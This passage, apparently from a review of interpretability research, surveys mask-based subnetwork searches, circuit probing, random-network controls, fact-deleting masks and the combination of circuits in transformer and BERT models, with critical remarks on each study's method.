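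The best of 24 settings can score well even if the base model has no underlying structure of this kind. Suppose the ablation scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to any such structure. If the settings were independent, the best of 24 would beat the average by 1.95 standard deviations, or almost 10 points. The real advantage is probably smaller, since similar settings give similar masks and the accuracy requirement excludes some settings. Testing on fresh examples does not remove this advantage if the chosen mask happens to delete more weights that matter for "inside".

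The random models had no such advantage, and the borrowed settings may also have worked poorly for them. A learning rate that works for trained weights may not work for random ones, so a random model may have scored poorly only because its mask was badly trained.

This arrangement favoured the trained model, so the three comparisons that found no significant difference are hard to dismiss. The significant differences are weaker evidence, but nobody can tell how much weaker without running the missing search. With three random networks for each of the ten subroutines in the control, the search would take 720 masks. At about an hour per mask, that is 30 days on one graphics card, which is a long time for a control but feasible.

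Methods other than mask searches also find structure in untrained networks. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a language model with 410 million weights from scratch and, at every step, listed the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on each of 14 tasks. Two of the tasks required a noun to agree with a word such as "this" or "these", one using regular nouns and the other irregular nouns. Before any weights changed, the lists for these two tasks shared 15.3% of their neurons, compared with 1% for random lists and a baseline of 4.2% from related tasks. When an adjective came between the two words, the overlap with the other versions was below 3%.

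The untrained model had learned no grammar, so this pattern must come from its architecture and the form of the sentences. A researcher who saw only the trained model might easily have attributed the pattern to learning. The result supports Lepori and colleagues' decision to run a random control, which many studies of this kind omit, and suggests that methods that don't involve masks also need such controls.

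In their study of networks with a sparsity penalty, Shi and colleagues avoided the selection problem by using the same cutoff for every task instead of tuning their search towards separable parts. The parts they found still did better on their own task than on the others. This held across 30 training runs for arithmetic on binary numbers, logical rules and arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits, and in 23 runs of a small transformer. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce specialised parts. But the networks had a separate output, with its own feedback, for every rule, so it is much weaker evidence that a network forms subroutines it was not explicitly trained to perform.

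### The effect of pretraining

Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiment with base models that started from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Pretraining made the results more consistently modular in language but not in vision.

One possible explanation for the difference is that a noun's number helps predict missing verbs, pronouns and determiners in nearly any text, so pretraining would favour representing number separately from any single agreement rule. Representing whether one abstract shape lies inside another may not be as useful in ordinary image pretraining. However, the language experiments covered only two grammatical rules and one small model, so the difference could also come from these particular tasks.

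*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) studied a case where the inherited structure is easier to control. Before ordinary pretraining, its models learned formal languages, sets of symbol strings generated by strict rules. One such language uses several kinds of brackets; each kind must balance, but different kinds may cross. The hypothesis was that a subnetwork formed on such strings later represents the nested structure of sentences.

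The study pruned the models and compared the subnetwork with randomly masked ones. When only the subnetwork remained, performance on morphology, the internal structure of words, fell much more than on syntax. This fits the hypothesis, since brackets have nesting but no word endings. However, training on brackets also improved the full models' performance on morphology, so the benefit was not confined to the subnetwork. Models that had never seen the formal language did better on some kinds of grammatical test.

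Li and Li found that during the first steps of ordinary pretraining, the neuron overlap between the two agreement tasks stayed almost flat for 17 steps, then rose in two sudden jumps to between 53% and 61%. A second training run showed the same two jumps at slightly different times. Tasks about physics and about other people's beliefs showed no lasting change, and the model was not yet improving at them. So pretraining strengthened a pattern that was there from the beginning, but only where the model was learning something. They measured neuron sharing between two similar tasks rather than the separation of subroutines within one task, and they covered only a very early part of training.

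### Why an earlier study reached a different conclusion

Csordás and colleagues concluded from their experiments on SCAN that networks don't combine general rules in the way compositional generalisation requires. Lepori and colleagues reconcile the two findings by pointing out that the studies searched for different things. The SCAN masks isolated whatever part of the network sufficed for one portion of the dataset, not the part that performs a particular operation, such as repeating any action followed by "twice". A network could contain a part for that operation and still fail Csordás and colleagues' test.

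On this reading, Lepori and colleagues' result extends the earlier experiment in which Csordás and colleagues found partly separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication. Those were complete tasks, whereas "inside" is only a step towards the answer.

This reconciliation is fair, and the redundancy objection to the SCAN experiment makes it more plausible, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about reuse. Each base model in the newer study learned a single compound rule. A network trained on Inside-Contact never has to use its "inside" check with "number", so the experiment cannot show whether the check could be reused for a second purpose. No one went back to SCAN to search for the part that handles "twice", which would have been the most direct way to settle the question.

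### Steps inside larger language models

In 2025, researchers studied a similar question in language models, mostly by reading intermediate results from activations instead of masking weights. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 15 two-step tasks. In one task, the model must find the opposite of a word and capitalise it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". The prompt contains five solved examples but never shows the intermediate word.

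They then stopped the model from attending to the examples from a certain layer onwards. When they did this from an early layer, the model often gave the result of only one step, such as "slow" without the capital, but from a later layer it gave the full answer. So the rule for one step seems to be available several layers before the rule for the other. When the model ran without this intervention, the intermediate word also became the most prominent candidate in the middle layers, before the final answer replaced it. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so steps in different layers must use different weights.

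Another test in the same study gave more mixed evidence. Yang and colleagues took the average activations from prompts for the compound task and inserted them into prompts for a single step, with no solved examples. They then measured how much of the benefit of solved examples this restored. The average across six tasks in Llama-3.1-8B was 66%, which they interpreted as evidence of reusable representations of the steps. But in all six tasks, the activations restored at least 88% of the benefit for one step and less than half for the other. For the opposite and the capital letter, the figures were 92% and 24%. As with the mask settings, these figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the layer that worked best after all were tried.

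Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that a single model may solve some compound tasks in steps and others directly. They used 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth. To see whether a model computes the director along the way, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to show which words those activations would favour.

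The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed a clear signal for the intermediate result when it had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, but no sign of the director when it had to give the birth year of a film's director. In 82% of individual examples, the signal for the intermediate result was either strong or almost absent. When the model had to add a number and then double the sum, whether the intermediate result appeared could depend on whether the number was 10 or 100.

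They explain this by how the model represents words, as points in a space with many dimensions. For some tasks, moving every input by the same distance in the same direction lands close to the right answer. The better such a shift worked, the less the model appeared to compute the intermediate result. How well the shift worked accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in the 3-billion-weight model, and 66% on average across the models they tested. They suggest that a model treats a relation as a single unit if it learned to represent that relation well during pretraining, and otherwise puts it together from steps.

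If networks solve some tasks in steps and others by shortcuts, that would help to explain why the results of Lepori and colleagues varied so much from one rule to the next. It would also mean that we shouldn't expect one answer for all tasks. However, the logit lens may miss intermediate results that exist in another form, although a second decoding method and direct interventions on the activations gave similar results. Finding an intermediate result also doesn't show that each step has its own removable part.

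### Separate parts and new combinations

Intuitively, subroutines matter because they should help a network handle new combinations. A network with separate checks for "inside" and "number" should handle a new rule that joins them more easily than a network with a template for each rule it was trained on. Lepori and colleagues did not test this, and it doesn't follow from their results. Their test puzzles measured how the models organised a familiar task, because the base models' training data could include examples that failed either condition.

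Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that a network can have decomposable representations without using them systematically. Systematicity here means that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In one of their examples, a task's separate variables could be read from a transformer's activations, but the model still failed on new combinations. It succeeded only when an additional network received those variables explicitly. They also note that one unsystematic component in a chain can make the output unsystematic even when the other components are systematic.

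Language models often fail at a compound task even when they can do each of its steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick selected questions for which a model could perform both steps separately, and counted how often it still got the compound question wrong. For Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, the failure rate ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Over four representative tasks, the rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no gain between the versions with 70 and 405 billion weights. Models that write out their reasoning did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 18% of the questions, compared with 49% for the company's GPT-4o, which answers directly.

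How visible the intermediate result was accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks, so answers computed directly, without that step, were often right too. Khandelwal and Pavlick still expect the stepwise mechanism to generalise better, but they did not test this, and their questions concern facts and operations that may have appeared many times in the models' training data.

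Networks with built-in modules provide some evidence that a suitable division into parts can help a network generalise. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compared three architectures on inputs outside the range of the training data, and only the one with modular connections generalised far beyond that range. This comparison provides little evidence about whether the parts found by a mask in an ordinary network are the ones that help it generalise.

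Kumon and Yanaka tested the connection more directly in a small transformer trained to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the new sentences, they modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model translated 47% of the new sentences correctly. A mask trained on half of them produced a subnetwork that scored 91% on the other half and almost 100% on ordinary sentences.

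The mask could have created this ability, but other results suggest that the search could not create just any ability and depended heavily on the base model. When the phrase modified the subject instead, as in "the friend in the room broke a cup", the full model scored 0% and the subnetwork 57%, with large differences between runs. In a version of the task where the model turned sentences into logical formulas, the subnetwork for subjects reached only 12%.

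Kumon and Yanaka then erased information about grammatical structure from the activations, layer by layer. In most cases the subnetwork's accuracy on indirect objects dropped almost to zero, so it relied on that structure. But the translation subnetwork kept part of its ability after they erased all information about which words depend on which. They conclude that it uses both grammatical structure and a non-compositional method, and that the model acquired the latter early in training, while the subnetwork's accuracy on new sentences was still rising slowly. A subnetwork can therefore generalise much better than the full network without being purely compositional, and the full network may make little use of it.

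## Locating linguistic properties, intermediate variables and facts

A network computes many things that never appear in its output. For example, a language model has to determine whether the subject is singular or plural to choose between "is" and "are". Researchers usually look for such a property with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict it from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. But a large probe may learn to compute the property from the words instead of detecting a result the model has already computed.

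### Probing by deletion

To reduce this risk, Cao and colleagues masked BERT's own weights, a method they call subnetwork probing. They trained the mask together with a simple final layer that turned BERT's outputs into labels. Their ordinary probe used the same kind of final layer but added a trainable network with one hidden layer before it. They looked for parts of speech, grammatical dependencies between words, and names of people, places and organisations.

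As a control, they repeated the search on two altered versions of BERT. One had random layers in place of the trained ones, and the other also had random word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on both altered versions.

| Property | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers | Random layers and embeddings |
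|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | ordinary | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependencies | mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependencies | ordinary | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names | ordinary | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask is less able than the other probe to learn a task on its own. This is clear in only one of the six comparisons on random models, names with random embeddings. In the others, the two probes score within about three points of each other. However, the gap between the trained model and the random ones is larger with the mask in every case, so the mask distinguishes them better. The high scores for parts of speech with random layers are unsurprising, since the word alone is often enough to identify its part of speech.

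Cao and colleagues also compared accuracy with complexity, the number of bits needed to write down the probe. A mask takes one bit per entry. The ordinary probe has nearly 1.2 million adjustable numbers at full size, and they made it simpler by restricting its hidden layer. The mask was more accurate at every level of complexity, even if each number in the ordinary probe counted as a single bit. For parts of speech and dependencies, the mask did well with only 72 bits, each of which kept or deleted one of BERT's 72 large matrices. The ordinary probe's accuracy was already falling steeply at about 20,000 bits. These counts leave out the final layer, which both probes train.

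A mask also shows where a property depends on the model's weights. In trained BERT, the weights the mask kept for parts of speech were in the earliest layers, followed by those for dependencies and then those for names. With random layers, the kept weights were spread evenly, so the order probably comes from training.

### Clustering outputs by a hypothesised variable

Subnetwork probing still needs a trained final layer, and it doesn't test whether the model uses the property. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduces circuit probing, which removes this layer and adds an ablation test. Researchers have to name one variable that the model might compute, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, but they need no theory of the rest of the computation.

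In a transformer, each attention or feedforward block adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token. If a block computes the number of the subject, some part of it should produce similar outputs for all singular subjects and different ones for plural subjects. Circuit probing searches one block at a time for such a part. It runs the frozen model up to that block, applies a mask to the block's neurons and compares the outputs for a batch of examples. For example i, it computes

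(sum of e^sim(i, j) over examples j with the same label) / (sum of e^sim(i, k) over all other examples k)

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the first example is compared with one other singular subject and one plural subject. If its similarity to both is 0, the fraction is 0.5. If its similarity is 1 to the singular one and −1 to the plural one, the fraction rises to 2.718 / (2.718 + 0.368) = 0.88. Gradient descent adjusts the mask by continuous sparsification to raise this fraction, with a penalty on the mask's size.

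To test the result, Lepori and colleagues pick one random output for each value of the variable and give each new example the label of the closest of these outputs. They then remove the selected weights and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

They first tried this on a one-layer transformer that computes a² − b² modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing by 113). The model could square both numbers and subtract, or it could use the identity a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). Both methods give the same result, so you can't tell from the model's answers which one it uses. For example, with a = 20 and b = 5, the first method gives 400 − 25 = 375 and the second gives 25 × 15 = 375, so the remainder is 36 either way.

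In the attention block, the nearest-neighbour test recovered a² and −b² with 99% accuracy, but a + b and a − b with only 1%. The baseline for the 99% is 50%, because a and 113 − a have the same square modulo 113, so a block that only identified the number would match the reference example for about half of the inputs.

Removing the weights for either square reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to less than 1%. However, each mask kept about 53% of the block's weights, and removing that many might ruin the model whatever they computed. The masks for a + b and a − b are more informative. They came out empty because no part of the block produced the required clusters. The model also learned to compute a² faster than an untrained model did, and a + b more slowly, which also suggests that it uses the squares rather than a + b and a − b.

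Another experiment shows why the nearest-neighbour test is necessary. Lepori and colleagues trained a model on a² + b and searched for b², which the task doesn't require. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% for identifying b alone, whereas ordinary probes scored 100% because they could learn the square of each number themselves. Removing the weights selected for b² still destroyed the model's performance, so the ablation alone would have wrongly suggested that the model used b².

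The same model memorised its training examples long before it could solve new ones. The score for a² rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, when accuracy on new examples was still low. That accuracy reached its maximum only around epoch 17,500. The part that computes a² therefore seems to have formed well before its effect was visible in the model's answers.

### A variable shared by two tasks

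Lepori and colleagues also trained a model on two tasks with one variable in common. The input is a task symbol followed by a, b and c. The first task needs a modulo 29 and b modulo 31, and the second needs a modulo 29 and c modulo 23. They searched for each variable separately in each task and then removed the selected weights:

| Variable removed | Task used for the search | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
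|---|---|---|---|
| a modulo 29 (shared) | 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| a modulo 29 (shared) | 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| b modulo 31 (task 1 only) | 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| c modulo 23 (task 2 only) | 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

Removing the shared variable ruins both tasks, whichever task the search used. Removing a variable that only one task needs mainly hurts that task, but the other also loses much of its accuracy, so the separation is partial. The separation also depends on which matrix the researchers removed weights from. The weights for b and c overlapped almost completely in the matrix that produces the attention block's output, so the researchers removed weights only from the matrix before it, where the two sets were mostly distinct.

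The model therefore uses the same computation in both tasks. This is compatible with the double-addition experiment, where the networks learned the same function twice but received the two pairs of numbers at different inputs. Here, *a* always arrives at the same position and needs the same operation, so the model can share the computation without routing anything.

### Agreement in language models

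In GPT-2 small, Lepori and colleagues searched for the part that tracks whether a noun is singular or plural when the model has to choose a matching verb or a pronoun such as "themselves". Their sentences contained a distracting noun, as in "the authors behind the assistants", which should continue with "are". For both kinds of agreement, removing the selected part of the attention block in layer 6 had the largest effect. It also made the model worse at sentences with two distracting nouns, which the search had not used. Removing random parts of the same size had no such effect.

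The parts for verbs and pronouns were in the same block but hardly overlapped. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the method found a part for pronouns in layer 7 but none whose removal substantially harmed verb agreement. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found more sharing in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of units whose activation strength differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. The sets for two different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, while a set for agreement and a set for another phenomenon shared 6% to 8%. Random sets would share 1%.

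This does not directly contradict the result from GPT-2 small, because the units that respond to a grammatical error may not be the ones that track a noun's number beforehand. Also, when several units are redundant, a sparse mask may keep different ones for each kind of agreement. The evidence that the shared units are specific to grammar is also limited. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped nouns or verbs without making the sentences ungrammatical, the units that responded still overlapped by 13% with the agreement units. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another.

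*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of verb agreement. It reports a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b, a model with a billion weights. Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb.

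They measured the model's preference for the correct verb as a difference in log probability. It fell from 3.48 in the intact model to 0.76 when they replaced the circuit's activations with averages, so they call the circuit 78% necessary. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. This moved the preference from 3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to a complete reversal at −3.48. This is a milder test than running the circuit alone, because the rest of the model remains in place. They selected the circuit partly by hand, but it worked almost as well on sentences from Wikipedia, with scores of 73% and 82%.

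The model could already handle agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. At that point, two heads in the last layer carried most of the information, but by step 18,000 a head in an earlier layer had become the most important. In ten smaller models, the three most important heads also changed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

### Training a mask to delete facts

Most searches train a mask for sufficiency and test necessity only afterwards. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) instead trained masks for necessity in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*. They looked for weights in GPT-2 whose removal would erase a small set of facts, such as "a chart is a map", and leave everything else intact.

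They use Gumbel-sigmoid masks, but during training they run the model with the inverted mask, (1 − m) ⊙ θ. The loss has four terms:

L = 1.5 × L_suppress + L_facts + L_text + λ × L_size

L_suppress is low when the remaining model assigns equal probability to every word in its vocabulary as the end of a target fact. L_facts and L_text are low when its predictions for other facts and for ordinary text match those of the original model. L_size penalises the average probability of selecting a weight. Without L_facts, the mask damaged the model's ability to complete any fact of this form.

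Bayazit and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The table gives the average increase in perplexity in GPT-2 small for seven sets of 11 to 19 facts. The researchers masked only the upper half of the layers, and the percentages refer to that half.

| What they removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
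|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask over weights (1.4%) | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights (1.4%) | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned mask over neurons (4.7%) | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons (4.7%) | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The original perplexities were about 162, 73 and 38. Removing the selected weights therefore had a large effect on the target facts and almost none on the rest. The effect also held when the researchers rephrased the facts.

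For comparison, they trained masks for sufficiency on the same facts, rewarding the subnetwork for completing them on its own. These subnetworks were also small, and removing them made the target facts much less likely, but it damaged other facts too. A subnetwork that has to complete "a chart is a" on its own needs the parts of the model that complete facts in general, as well as whatever is specific to charts. A mask trained for necessity can leave the general parts in the model, and the terms for other facts and text in its training objective encourage this.

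Showing that weights are necessary for a fact is also ambiguous, because damage to any step needed to produce the fact can make it unavailable. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search three times for the same facts, only about 3.7% of the weights selected in any run appeared in all three. For three different sets of facts, searched with the same random seed, the figure was 3.6%. The position of a selected weight is therefore very weak evidence of which facts it helps to express, although using the same seed may have increased the overlap between the different sets.

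Removing any one of the three subnetworks for one set of facts suppresses those facts. The model therefore more likely depends on weights in all three than holds a backup copy in each, because backup copies would still produce the facts after one subnetwork was removed. Each search probably finds one of many places where the model's expression of the facts can be interrupted. The weights it finds may be critical for expressing a fact without storing it.

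To test whether the knowledge was still missing after further training, the researchers removed a subnetwork for everyday facts and fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions. When they trained only the final layer, accuracy fell by 14.4 percentage points on questions that needed the removed facts and by 6.8 on the whole test. When they trained all the weights, accuracy fell by 3.6 and 5.1 points respectively, with no sign of a loss specific to the removed facts.

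### Neurons with several functions

The masks over neurons suppressed the target facts but harmed other facts more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the same neurons contribute to both sets of facts. This problem also led Csordás and colleagues to mask single weights instead. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) similarly reports that ablating selected weights worked far better than ablating selected neurons for removing unwanted abilities from language models.

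The problem also affects circuit probing, which masks neurons. Lepori and colleagues point out that ablating the selected neurons isolates a variable only if those neurons do nothing else, and that this is unlikely to be completely true. They rely on the size penalty to reduce the problem.

Neurons can still be useful for this purpose in larger models. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) trained masks over neurons and attention heads in four models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They looked for the part responsible for one fact (e.g. the capital of France) in one format (e.g. an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify). Their loss combines necessity and sufficiency with a term for preserving other facts in the same format and the same fact in other formats. To test sufficiency, they replaced "France" in the question with meaningless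 symbols and copied in the selected part's activations from the original question.

In tests of OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, removing the selected part lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and by no more than 8% elsewhere. Copying its activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless symbols. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the same fact separately for different formats. They prevented the masks for one fact from sharing components, but the masks were almost disjoint even without this restriction.

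However, the loss rewards a mask for leaving the other formats intact. A model with a single store of facts and a separate route from it to each format could also contain such parts, because cutting one route would affect only one format. The researchers' evidence from training, which does not depend on the masks, makes a single store less likely. In 48% of testable cases in OLMo-3-7B, the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and handle another format in general, but could not yet retrieve the fact in that second format.

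They also found that a model could often recover a fact by reasoning in text. For facts about which country a landmark is in, removing the part of Gemma-2-9B used for a format reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the parts for other formats did more harm when the model reasoned first, which suggests that it was using them.

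A model can also retain a fact that it no longer gives in any direct answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) studies ROME and MEMIT, two methods that replace a fact by changing weights in a few feedforward blocks. After an edit, a model might complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". The researchers trained a single mask over the edited weights of many such models to restore the original answers.

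In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, a trained mask that deleted 10% of the weights in the edited layer made the model rank the original answer above the edited one again for 82% of edits not used to train the mask. In 77% of cases, the model's top answer matched that of the unedited model. The mask was not trained on those original answers, so the edited model must still have contained most of them. Holmov and colleagues found that the edits produce an exaggerated signal, which receives too much attention in later layers and overrides the original fact.

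## Combining subnetworks and explaining compositional generalisation

If a network builds complex abilities from reusable parts, the subnetwork for one operation should help with related operations, and joining two subnetworks might produce an ability that neither has alone. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested both ideas on a model that edits strings of symbols.

### Ten operations in one model

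The model is a transformer with 58 million weights. Its encoder reads an instruction and a string, and its decoder writes the result one symbol at a time, using cross-attention to look up the encoder's output. It learned ten operations and their combinations from a dataset called PCFG SET. Six of them change a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
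| copy | A B C D | 100% |
| echo | A B C D D | 99.9% |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D | 94.3% |
| reverse | D C B A | 98.9% |
| swap | D B C A | 99.6% |
| shift | B C D A | 99.2% |

The other four take two strings and either join them, in one of the two possible orders, or delete one of them. The model was least accurate at joining, at 83% to 85%.

For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues generated 20,000 examples that used no other operation. They then trained a mask by continuous sparsification, with one entry for each number that an attention or feedforward block outputs. They use "circuit" for the part of the model that the mask keeps. Training favours small circuits that give the same probabilities as the full model, even when the model is wrong. They replaced each removed activation with its average over examples of the same operation.

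To score a circuit, they compare its probabilities Q for the next symbol with the full model's probabilities P. With M = (P + Q)/2, the faithfulness score is

F = 1 − ½ × [sum of P log₂(P/M) + sum of Q log₂(Q/M)]

where the sums run over all possible symbols. F is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 if they have no symbol in common. Suppose the full model is certain that the next symbol is A. A circuit that gives A a probability of 90% scores 0.95, and one that gives it 50% still scores 0.69. A score in the middle of the range can therefore hide a lot of disagreement.

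All six circuits for single strings scored above 0.94 on their own operation, and the four for pairs of strings scored between 0.90 and 0.99. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap also did well on copy. Given the copy instruction, the repeat circuit copied 90% of strings correctly. The copy circuit could not do the other operations, even though a model could in principle repeat a string by copying it twice.

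Averages over a whole string can exaggerate how much two operations have in common. Swap changes only the first and last symbols, so a circuit that always copies gets most of the string right. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap over all symbols but 0.01 on the symbols where the two operations give different results, because it kept copying when instructed to swap.

The frozen averages may partly explain this. Suppose a neuron is active when the instruction is "copy" and inactive otherwise. Its average over the copy examples is high, so a mask that removes the neuron freezes it in the active state. The rest of the model then receives the signal for "copy" whatever the instruction is. The circuit may therefore keep performing its own operation partly because of the constants around it, rather than because of the neurons the mask selected.

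### Overlap between the circuits

Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more (0.36 to 0.42), and about 60% of the smaller circuit in each pair lay inside the larger one. Two random masks that each keep 20% of the activations, about the size of the repeat circuit, would have an IoU of 0.11. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others.

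The overlap between circuits is some evidence that they share mechanisms, but part of it probably comes from what every operation needs. Any operation has to move symbols from the encoder to the decoder through cross-attention, and in the decoder the copy circuit kept most of the cross-attention and almost nothing else. Overlap also predicted poorly whether one circuit could do another's task. The reverse, swap and shift circuits shared the most neurons but did worse on each other's tasks than some pairs with less overlap.

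Overlap can even depend on how a researcher breaks ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, selected the ten most important attention heads in each of two versions of a model that writes proofs. Using the same circuits and scores, they got an average IoU of 0.67 between the two selections when they broke ties by the heads' position in the model, and 0.03 when they broke ties at random.

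Two functions can be separable even if they share neurons. Saha and colleagues report that vision models represent an image's content and its artistic style in separable subspaces, although many of the same neurons are used for both. They found the same for grammar and meaning in language models. In such cases, neuron masks for the two functions would overlap heavily.

### Joining two circuits

Mondorf and colleagues joined two circuits by keeping every activation that either mask had selected. For everything else, they used the averages from the first circuit's operation, so the order of the two circuits matters. The repeat circuit got 6% of echo problems right and the reverse circuit got none, but together they got 78%. This table shows what happened when they joined swap and repeat:

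| Circuit | echo | repeat | reverse | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| swap | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| repeat | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| swap and repeat joined | 13% | 0% | 56% | 84% | 31% |

The joined circuit was much better at reverse and shift than either circuit alone, and still good at swap, but it failed completely at repeat. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added neurons move the first circuit's activations towards a region that suits another operation the model has learned. They see the results as a sign of some modularity.

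However, the full model can already do all of these operations, and the instruction is still in the input. Every neuron added to a circuit brings it closer to the full model, so the joined circuit may recover part of an ability that the masks had removed. Adding the same number of random neurons instead would show how much of the gain comes from size. The joined circuit lost the ability to repeat even though it contains every neuron of the repeat circuit, so size can't be the whole explanation. The frozen averages are a plausible cause of this loss, since they came from swap examples. Joining the circuits in the opposite order, with averages from repeat examples, would test this.

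For these reasons, the unions are weak evidence that the model itself combines operations in this way. They do show that a circuit's function depends on its surroundings, so two circuits may not both keep working when combined.

### Models with known circuits

To check their search, Mondorf and colleagues wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap, and used a compiler called Tracr to turn each into the weights of a small transformer. The compiler determines which neurons carry out the program, so they knew in advance which neurons the search should find. The search recovered all of them, and the circuits matched the compiled models' outputs perfectly. This was true even for the echo program, which was faulty and gave the right answer only 42% of the time. This confirms that the search looks for what a model does rather than the best way to do the task.

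But these models were easy cases because they had one to six layers, worked on strings of four symbols, and contained little besides the program. A trained model may also contain redundant routes, and Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their objective rewards a subnetwork for being faithful and small, but not for being complete, that is, for including everything the model uses for the task.

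Low overlap between two circuits may therefore only mean that the masks kept different routes. Repeating the search doesn't solve this problem. Five searches for one of the joining operations, each with a different random seed, gave exactly the same mask. But continuous sparsification involves no random draws, so all five may have missed the same alternative routes.

The choice of replacement value also affected the results. When Mondorf and colleagues set removed activations to zero instead of their averages, they found circuits of similar size but often with different neurons. The results for pairs of strings hardly changed. For single strings, however, the circuits were less faithful, and it was no longer evident that echo, repeat and swap could all copy. The claim that these operations contain a copying part therefore depends on using averages, when zeros would also be a reasonable choice.

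### How a subnetwork handles new sentences

The string operations were all familiar to the model, but Kumon and Yanaka tested a subnetwork of a translation model on phrases in positions where they had never occurred in training. When the phrases modified indirect objects, the subnetwork's accuracy was 91%, almost double the full model's. When the task was to produce logical formulas instead of Japanese, a mask raised accuracy on the same kind of sentence from 55% to 91%.

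Kumon and Yanaka used a method called LEACE to erase grammatical information from the activations. They erased either phrase boundaries or the dependencies between words, such as "girl" being the object of "gave". If each word is labelled by whether a phrase begins there, for example, LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the labels better than by always giving the same answer.

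Erasing all of this information usually reduced accuracy on the new sentences to almost zero, but accuracy fell much less when they erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects. Translating "gave the girl in the room a hat" by grammatical rules requires the information that "in the room" belongs with "the girl", so if the subnetwork used only such rules, its accuracy should also have fallen to zero. The smaller drop is further evidence that it also used a non-compositional method.

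They got nearly the opposite result for phrases that modify subjects, as in "the friend in the room broke a cup". Erasing the boundaries of these phrases did almost as much damage as erasing all phrase boundaries, so the subnetwork's correct answers seem to have depended on the grammar. Yet it got far fewer of its sentences right than the subnetwork for indirect objects did. Its accuracy rose considerably when they erased information about phrases that modify direct objects, which suggests that it had relied too heavily on the position of modifying phrases in training. So the subnetwork that seemed to depend more on the relevant grammar generalised worse, though its task was also harder.

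Repeating the erasure at different points in training gave evidence that the non-compositional method developed early. With grammatical information erased, the translation subnetwork's accuracy on new indirect objects hardly changed after about 200 of the 500 passes through the data. Without the erasure, accuracy kept improving until the end, so the later gains came from a part that depended on grammatical information.

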